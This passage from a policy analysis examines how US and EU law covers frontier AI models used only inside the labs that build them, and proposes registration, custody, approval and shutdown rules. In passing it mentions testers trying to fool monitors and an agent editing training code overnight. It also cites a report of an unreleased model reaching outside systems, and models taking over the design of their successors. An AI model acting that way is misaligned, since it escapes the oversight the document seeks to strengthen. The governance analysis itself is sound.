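A general-purpose model that also handles legal and personnel work has more than one purpose. The hardest case is a model that a lab builds only to do AI research, such as OpenAI's internal prototype. The lab would say that the model's purpose is purely scientific. A regulator would reply that the research leads to products, but almost all industrial research does, and the act doesn't specify how closely the research must be tied to a product. The act probably covers a commercial lab in the EU that uses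 an unreleased model for everyday business, but it would be much riskier to assume that it covers a research prototype.

### The Code of Practice and the Commission

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how companies that sign it can meet the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models. The code can't extend the act to models the act doesn't cover. For covered models, signatories agree to assess systemic risk throughout a model's life, including before release, and to reassess it after certain changes, such as giving the model new tools.

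A signatory also writes a detailed report on each model. According to Charnock and colleagues, the report must describe how the company has used the model, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. But the company has to submit this report only once it places the model on the market. Kwon and Casper conclude that, for a model kept inside the company, officials mainly get the company's general safety framework and reports of serious incidents.

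The Code's incident rules are broader than California's. They cover serious cybersecurity breaches as well as deaths, even if the company never releases the model. Companies have between 2 and 15 days to report, depending on severity. An intrusion like the one at Hugging Face seems more likely to count as an incident under the Code than under SB 53.

The European Commission has been able to enforce the act's model duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers far exceed those in the state laws. The Commission appears to have brought no public enforcement case about internal use by early December, so Pistillo's arguments remain untested.

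### Three gaps, checked against current law

Kwon and Casper compared the laws in January 2026, along with a proposed federal bill, and found three gaps. Most of their comparison still holds.

The first gap is that neither California nor New York defines "extensive" internal use. The word appears only in the clause about reviewing risk before a company uses a model widely, and the duty to send summaries covers internal use of any extent. Kwon and Casper, who criticize the missing definition, therefore overstate the problem when they treat the word as the trigger for regulation. New York's office can also define the term by regulation, but SB 53 gives California's emergency office no such power.

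They also found that the laws rely on occasional assessments of systems that keep changing. A lab might assess a model in January, then train it further and connect it to new tools every day in February. Each change could seem too small to report, even if together they made the model far more capable. Mythos Preview was used internally for six weeks before its announcement, and a period that short could fall entirely between two quarterly summaries. The Code's triggers should work better than a fixed date, but the company decides whether a change is large enough to meet them.

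The third gap is that regulators know too little. They can't ask about a model they haven't heard of, and a summary contains the company's conclusions but not the test results. New York's register will list developers but not their models, so it will only partly solve the first problem.

In January, Kwon and Casper found no independent verification in California or New York. This is starting to change in California. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes two recently signed laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, which create a framework for independent organisations that assess AI models and a state register of AI auditors. The laws should make it easier to find a qualified auditor, but in November the governor's office was still recommending that the state make independent oversight mandatory.

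### What a useful report would contain

Charnock and colleagues point out that neither SB 53 nor the Code specifies what developers should disclose about internal use. They propose four categories of information.

| Category | What Larkmoor might report | Risk of disclosing it |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How far the model exceeds public ones at hacking or AI research, and its share of the company's internal computing | Competitors learn its strategy and may speed up their own research |
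| Usage | Which tasks the model does, and for how long it works without a person guiding it | It reveals how the company trains its models and may attract criticism |
| Safety mitigations | What monitoring it uses, and whether testers have managed to fool the monitors | Attackers, or a misaligned model, learn how to get past them |
| Governance | Who has access, which uses it forbids, and what happens after a warning | Managers may avoid looking for problems they would have to disclose |

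They would limit these risks by publishing only a general summary and giving the details to regulators or trusted outside experts. If even that is too much, they would start with four questions. Which worrying behaviours does the company watch for, and what will it do if it sees one? How do its internal models differ in ability from public ones? What safeguards do the internal models have? What share of the changes to its training process does a human expert review, and how?

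The last question is especially valuable for an unreleased model. If Larkmoor reported that people had reviewed 90% of changes in March and 20% in June, officials would learn that the model was taking over the design of its successor, even if nothing else in the report changed. The figure could be misleading if reviewers approved changes without reading them, so Charnock and colleagues also want to know how the changes are reviewed.

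Charnock and colleagues recommend a report every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change. A short update would do if little had changed, which keeps the work manageable. Checking whether the reports are accurate is harder. They think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, partly because their published frameworks leave a record that others can use against them. This is too optimistic about confidential summaries, which competitors and journalists can't compare with the facts. Charnock and colleagues accept that reports are hard to verify, and they cite a better approach, in which METR assessed the risks of internal use after Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI voluntarily gave it access to their most capable internal models.

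### Reporting without approval

In *Trust but Verify* (2026), Singer and colleagues defend SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws. They argue that because AI changes so quickly, lawmakers may lock in bad rules if they act early and leave the public exposed if they wait. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that transparency alone is not enough.

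A reporting duty gives someone inside the company the job of assessing internal use and a reason to ask for the results before the next deadline. It also turns a voluntary promise into one that the attorney general can enforce. These benefits come with little burden, and they don't require officials to decide whether a model is safe, which few of them could do today.

But the duty gives officials almost no control over the model. Suppose Larkmoor truthfully reports that its model could help make a biological weapon and that its monitoring is poor. If its framework allows this, the company has complied, and California can't use SB 53 to make it stop. Larkmoor could even weaken the framework first, as long as it published the change and a justification within 30 days. If it broke the framework, a $1 million penalty would be small compared with the cost of pausing work on a leading model.

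The reports would be most useful to an authority that could act on them. BIS could restrict foreign access to the model, and the Commission could demand changes if the AI Act applied. But if Larkmoor's American staff used the model in San Francisco, an official who read an alarming summary could do little more than ask the company questions, which it might not answer.

Governor Gavin Newsom has begun to seek stronger powers. In September he ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans, reviving parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Under the resulting recommendations, published on 18 November, the state would set baseline standards, require independent testing during training, development and deployment, and expand incident reporting. It could also order an emergency shutdown and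 cap the use of AI to design successor systems. The legislature would have to turn these proposals into law.

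## Use by citizens inside the lab: what no rule covers and how one could

California's November recommendations would let the state order an emergency shutdown of a model. No US official clearly has that power today when only the developer's American staff use the model. Such use is purely internal if everyone involved is a citizen or permanent resident who works for the developer, the model runs on domestic computers, and nobody passes anything to outsiders. The clearest example is Larkmoor's engineer, who uses the model to write code for the company's own systems.

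### Larkmoor's week under four kinds of law

The table assumes Larkmoor earned enough last year to count as a large developer under California's SB 53. No possession permit exists for AI models, so the permit column shows what a rule copied from the pathogen permits might require.

| Act | Export rules | Pathogen-style permit | Secrecy law | California's reporting duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US engineer writes code with the model | No export | None for prompting with safeguards on | No limit on use | Covered by the internal-use summary |
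| Indian researcher copies the weights | Possibly a deemed export, but probably no licence needed | Approval for him and for the second machine | No limit on copying | The framework must cover security of the weights |
| He prompts the helpful-only version about biology | A deemed export only if an answer reveals controlled technology | Approval as a tester | No limit, since the subject isn't nuclear | Results may go into the summary |
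| British colleague logs in from London | An export if an answer contains controlled technology | None for prompting with safeguards on | Bars passing her nuclear weapons data | Covered by the summary |
| Outside evaluator tests the model | Depends on citizenship and on the answers | Approval if the safeguards are off | Bars passing on nuclear weapons data | No public report, since testing isn't deployment |
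| Agent works overnight | No export while no foreign person reads the output | A named person answers for the agent | No limit while nobody reads the output | Covered by the summary |

Nothing in the engineer's row would change if she stopped fixing billing software and started designing Larkmoor's next model, although her colleague on a work visa raises export questions by doing much less.

The agent is the hardest case to classify legally. It changed Larkmoor's training code, which may matter more than anything else that happened that week. But export law applies only when a foreign person receives something, and secrecy law applies only when somebody discloses something. If a foreign engineer reads the agent's log the next morning and finds controlled technology in it, Larkmoor may have made a deemed export at that point.

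California would learn something about the engineer's use of the model, at least in summary, but it couldn't stop her. The permit would need a new act of Congress.

### Why danger alone doesn't bring in export law

Under export law, a model's danger affects whether BIS controls it and which destinations need a licence, but it doesn't make domestic use an export. Suppose Larkmoor's model could design a pandemic virus. BIS could give it a control number, require a licence for export to every country and refuse every application, but the engineer could still use the model in San Francisco.

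BIS can't remove this limit by rewriting its regulations, because Congress gave it power over exports and over some kinds of help that Americans give to weapons programmes or foreign military intelligence, but not over ordinary use at home. The same limit applies when BIS sends a letter to one company. Lutnick's June order covered only exports, reexports and in-country transfers, according to Mayer Brown, so Anthropic's American staff were still legally free to use both models.

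Other laws apply once something goes wrong. If the engineer's work with the model damaged another company's systems, that company could sue Larkmoor. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that regulation should add to this liability, not replace it. Mowshowitz agrees, and thinks liability alone is not enough because the incentives are misaligned. One reason is that a company can't pay more than it has, so the threat of a lawsuit is weakest for the largest disasters.

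### The federal powers that remain

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president collect information about industries that matter to national defence, by subpoena if necessary. In October 2023 President Biden used it to demand reports from developers of very powerful models, and in September 2024 BIS proposed a lasting rule. A US company would have had to notify BIS every quarter if it was training a model with more than 10^26 operations, or planned to do so within six months. BIS would then have sent questions about who held the weights, how the company protected them and what it had found in its safety tests, and the company would have had 30 days to answer.

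The proposal didn't depend on a release or a foreign person, so it would have covered purely internal use. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and BIS never finished the rule. A later president could revive the idea without a new AI statute, but only to gather information, so BIS couldn't have used Larkmoor's answers to stop the engineer. Someone who wilfully refuses to answer faces at most a $10,000 fine and a year in prison, and this part of the act lapses unless Congress keeps renewing it.

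Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme in which officials can take up to 30 days to review a model for hacking abilities and other national security risks before its public release. The law firm HSF Kramer notes that the order expressly creates no licensing or permit requirement, but doubts that the scheme is really voluntary, because ten days after the order the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic, which had given the government a preview of its model.

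That threat works on a company that has foreign customers or foreign staff. But Larkmoor could assign only Americans to its model and never plan a release. Officials would then have no launch to review and no export to restrict.

The Federal Trade Commission investigates unfair and deceptive business practices. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the commission had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations and had reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents and safeguards. Such a demand can extend to internal use, for example if a company promised customers that their data was safe while an unmonitored internal model could read it. But a lab with no customers has made them no promises, and the commission would struggle to explain whom Larkmoor had deceived or harmed by letting its own engineer use its model.

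### A Senate bill and an outline for a stronger one

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, comes closer to covering a citizen who uses an unreleased model inside the lab. It would make developers of advanced AI take part in an Energy Department testing programme and hand over code, training data and weights on request. The testers would look for scheming and loss of control, which can happen before any release. But the bill bans only the deployment of a system whose developer hasn't complied, and it defines deployment as giving access outside the developer's custody.

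Kwon and Casper conclude that the government can't use this ban to enforce the duty to participate against a developer whose model never leaves the lab. The department also couldn't request the weights of a model it didn't know about. Congress could fix much of this by counting internal use as deployment and requiring developers to register.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation that would cover internal use. A company would have to assess the risks each time it began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and the government or licensed outsiders would have to test the model. The government could block internal training or use that posed an unacceptable risk to the public. The proposal is one chief executive's outline and not a bill. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei also backs three bills before Congress, but as part of an argument about how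 to slow down or restrain China.

### What the companies do by choice

OpenAI now reviews a model before it moves from research to use by staff, and again before release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes an earlier check, which would require structured safety documentation before a company continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results). OpenAI aspires to make this documentation match the safety cases used in aviation and nuclear power, which are detailed arguments from evidence about risk. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that in August OpenAI voluntarily paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run after an unreleased model reached outside systems during internal tests.

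Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, and the delay could grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Mythos Preview was announced six weeks after its internal launch, so such a wait would have covered the first third of that period. It wouldn't have stopped staff from using the model for other work.

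Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models until its safety measures catch up. The pause protects the public from misuse by customers. But if the company keeps training and using such models during the pause, more of its most capable systems will fall outside rules about release.

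In late September, six AI companies signed a White House accord that promises internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). The accord is voluntary, though Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the administration was considering whether to make it binding.

For now, enforcing these commitments is mostly up to the companies. However, California's attorney general can penalise a large developer for breaking its published safety framework, so a review or waiting period becomes enforceable if the company includes it in that document. OpenAI (2026) published a framework in May to show how it meets its legal duties, and said its broader safety policy includes internal practices that go beyond them. It is unclear whether the attorney general could enforce a practice that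 appears only in the broader policy or in a blog post.

Investors may have a claim if a listed company misleads them about its safeguards. Anthropic held its IPO on 19 November, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). But an investor would have to show that the company said something false, and Anthropic would not be misleading anyone if it openly shortened its wait from 14 days to two.

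### Regulating the company or the model

To cover the engineer, a law would have to apply because Larkmoor holds a dangerous model, no matter who uses it. Such a possession rule needs a trigger, most obviously the amount of computation used in training, the model's abilities in tests, or the company's size.

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue for basing regulation on company size. They compare AI developers with banks, where a failure in the firm's processes can suddenly make a safe product risky. A drug rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does after it leaves the factory. Regulators therefore approve drugs one at a time, but regulate many banks by type of institution.

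They consider training computation a poor guide to danger. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that gets better answers by spending longer on each question. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at mathematics and coding, though its training almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations. Computation is also hard to count. Suppose a Larkmoor training run fails after 7 × 10^25 operations. The company goes back to a snapshot saved at 3 × 10^25 and finishes the model with another 5 × 10^25. The operations that shaped the finished model come to 8 × 10^25, but Larkmoor performed 1.2 × 10^26 in total. A law with a threshold of 10^26 would cover the model only if it counted the total.

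A trigger based on tested abilities tracks the danger more closely, but it gives developers a reason not to test. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that dangerous behaviour is likely to appear during training, when a model's abilities are hardest to measure. Risk can also come from a combination of models. Larkmoor might have one model that works very well autonomously but knows little about pathogens, and a weaker one trained on private virology data. Each could pass its own test, but an agent using both could still be dangerous.

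One law proposed as an example would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development last year, or plans to this year. A spending test avoids the gap in SB 53's revenue test, and a company's spending shows up in payrolls and computing bills. The table compares the triggers for three holders, assuming that Larkmoor spends $1.5 billion a year.

| Trigger | Larkmoor, 2 × 10^26 operations | Biology lab, 10^24 operations, $40 million a year | Thief with Larkmoor's weights |
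|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10^26 operations | Covered | Missed | Covered |
| Dangerous ability in tests | Covered after the test | Covered after the test | Covered in theory, but nobody would run the test |
| More than $1 billion in spending | Covered | Missed | Missed |

Larkmoor might try to escape the spending test by splitting into two companies that spend $750 million each. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, for instance by using banking's tests of common control. So few firms work at the frontier that such a split would be easy to spot.

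Their answer to the biology lab is weaker. They accept that a spending test might not be enough if dangerous abilities spread to smaller developers, and say they have no very good solution. In a note, they say a law could also cover any developer whose model clearly shows highly dangerous abilities, as long as officials apply it with caution.

A good rule would probably use spending to decide which developers have the main duties, and add a criterion based on a model's abilities for specialised labs. That criterion could cover any developer that can't rule out a dangerous ability, so a developer that skipped testing would fall under the rule. OpenAI handled Astra in a similar way, slowing work on it before tests had confirmed its critical hacking skill. The law would have to limit this criterion to models trained on particular material, such as virology data or attack code, so that ordinary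 start-ups wouldn't have to prove they are harmless.

### A register with little in it

Registration would tell officials which companies to question. Larkmoor would name its owners, responsible official and storage sites, and would regularly report whether it had found major new abilities or dangerous behaviour in any model it was training, storing or using. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest this kind of regular report because it avoids having to define what counts as a new model. A lab that saves snapshots every few days and retrains old models could argue endlessly about that definition.

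Companies would object that a government file on their most secret work would attract spies and could leak. This concern is reasonable, since a foreign government could learn from even a one-line report that Larkmoor had found a way to automate cyberattacks, and would then know which company to steal from. The register itself can contain little that a competitor couldn't guess. The agency could keep the reports on a separate system, and its officials could read test results and technical details at the company's office without taking copies. Kwon and Casper point out that other high-risk industries already let regulators check confidential information without publishing it. Some risk of leaks would remain, but without required reports, officials would have to depend on the companies to volunteer what they find.

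### Custody standards and the cost to small firms

The custody part of the rule would legally require a good control plan, with guarded servers, logs and two-person approvals. The standard should also cover secret training methods and the vetting of staff. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that rules written only about models can miss both, so a developer could follow every such rule and still let a foreign government steal the method for building the next model.

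The industry may accept some of this. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to require developers, and the companies that host and run their models, to secure the systems they control. OpenAI cites its own Hugging Face break-in as a reason.

Security on this scale has large fixed costs, which a company like Google can bear more easily than a new competitor can, so large firms might welcome the rule. The $1 billion threshold addresses most of this concern, because a start-up below it would have no duties under the main rule. But a firm spending $950 million would have a strong reason to stop growing, so it would make sense to phase the duties in, with registration at a lower level of spending and full custody standards at a higher one. A small biology lab covered by the ability test could rent space on an approved host's servers instead of building its own.

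Kwon and Casper argue that competition discourages good security, because a lab that takes time to isolate its systems falls behind one that doesn't. A common standard might reduce this disadvantage among the covered companies, since all of them would have to isolate their systems.

### Approval before staff use

An approval rule has to define staff use. Kwon and Casper suggest considering whether the company relies on the model's work, whether the model can reach sensitive systems, and whether it runs with weaker safeguards. These questions follow the risk closely, but officials would depend on the company for the answers. They also mention an alternative, which is to limit the total computation used to run the model. Larkmoor could use a new model freely up to a fixed amount, enough for thorough testing, and would need approval to go further. An inspector could check the total against server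 records, but it would not measure how dangerous the work was.

Amodei's outline includes a waiting period as well as a power to block. A company couldn't use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones for an initial 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend. If Larkmoor finished training a model on 1 March, it might start isolated tests that day and, once it had approval, let the engineer use the model to write billing software. She couldn't use it to design its successor until 30 April at the earliest under a 60-day wait, or 30 May under a 90-day wait. A fixed wait spares officials from having to decide whether the model is safe.

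Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, uses his group's forecasting model to estimate the effect of such waits. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day wait, if the company kept to it throughout, would delay these milestones by about two and four weeks respectively. Lifland calls these estimates highly uncertain. They also assume that the wait applies to every small improvement, but a company could avoid the wait by describing each new snapshot as a minor update.

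Delays could hurt safety research, since OpenAI found some of its long-running model's faults only when staff used it. So the law should let a limited group use a new model from the first day, under close monitoring and full containment, to test it and study its faults. Some harm to research would remain. A technique that makes training more reliable can make a model both safer and more capable, and a company would be tempted to call all such work safety research.

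Nobody can yet certify that a frontier model is safe, so at first officials should base approval on things they can check, such as whether the company has run the promised tests, put the weights on approved servers and switched on its monitors. An official with such a checklist could have noticed before the Hugging Face break-in that OpenAI's monitors were off.

### Inspectors, and the threat to leave

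OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot that resembles inspection. Four outside groups, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, evaluate how well the company aligns and monitors its models. The pilot's rules provide for a secure workspace on site, conversations with employees, a way to settle disputes, and cooling-off periods to limit conflicts of interest. Anthropic has also begun working with embedded evaluators. Both companies admit these evaluators voluntarily, whereas a legal inspector could enter without an invitation and compare the logs with what the company had reported.

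A company such as Larkmoor that disliked inspection could threaten to move abroad. To take its model with it, it would have to send the weights out of the country, which is an ordinary export. BIS could require a licence for that export by sending the company a letter, so export rules would help keep the model in the country even though they can't restrict its use there. The company would also need new data centres and staff willing to relocate. But the rule wouldn't stop former employees from starting a new lab in a country without inspectors.

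Foreign competition is a more serious problem for any rule that slows American labs down. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would require an international agreement, because it would take many years of slower development, far longer than the US lead over China. That argument applies mainly to the waiting period. Custody standards and inspection make sense even if China agrees to nothing, because stealing an American model is one of the quickest ways for a foreign lab to catch up.

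The law would also need penalties that work on a company with nothing for sale. Kwon and Casper list fines scaled to revenue, limits on external release until the company complies, and personal liability for executives who knowingly misrepresent their internal systems. Larkmoor doesn't plan a release, so limits on release wouldn't deter it, and a fine scaled to its revenue could be very small. A better law would base the fine on the company's research spending and keep the liability for executives.

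### Emergency orders and the government's own interest

Under the last part of the rule, an agency could order Larkmoor to stop using a model and lock down the weights, much as officials can suspend work in a pathogen lab. Such an order is technically practical, since OpenAI has a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. The agency shouldn't be able to order a company to delete a model, because deletion can't be undone if the officials are wrong, and investigators may need the model to find out what happened.

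A government could use this power to punish a company it dislikes or to help a rival, and critics already suspected a similar motive behind the June order against Anthropic. Outsiders would find it harder to judge an order about purely internal use, since no customer would notice the model was gone. HSF Kramer describes the government as seeking unrestricted use of AI for itself, including in warfare, while limiting access for others. Officials might also stop a company from using a model and then offer to lift the order in return for access.

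Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process that prevents arbitrary and secret decisions. Lifland doubts that anyone can avoid disputed judgments while the science of measuring risk is so poor. Lifland still thinks the government should have the power, because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the public's safety against their own benefit. This argument is persuasive if the law tightly limits the power. The agency should give written reasons, and its order should expire after a couple of weeks unless a judge extends it. The agency shouldn't be one that buys or uses AI models for defence or intelligence, and it should have no right to take a copy of the weights.

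The risk of abuse would be greater if Congress extended the rule to everyone who holds a capable model. Ball and Ramakrishnan foresee pressure to do this if dangerous abilities spread widely. They warn that limits on possession would then seriously threaten personal liberty, and they doubt such limits would work for long without close cooperation between countries. The government could manage to inspect the five to ten American companies they counted at the frontier in 2025, but to enforce the same rule against people running downloaded models at home, it would have to search private computers.
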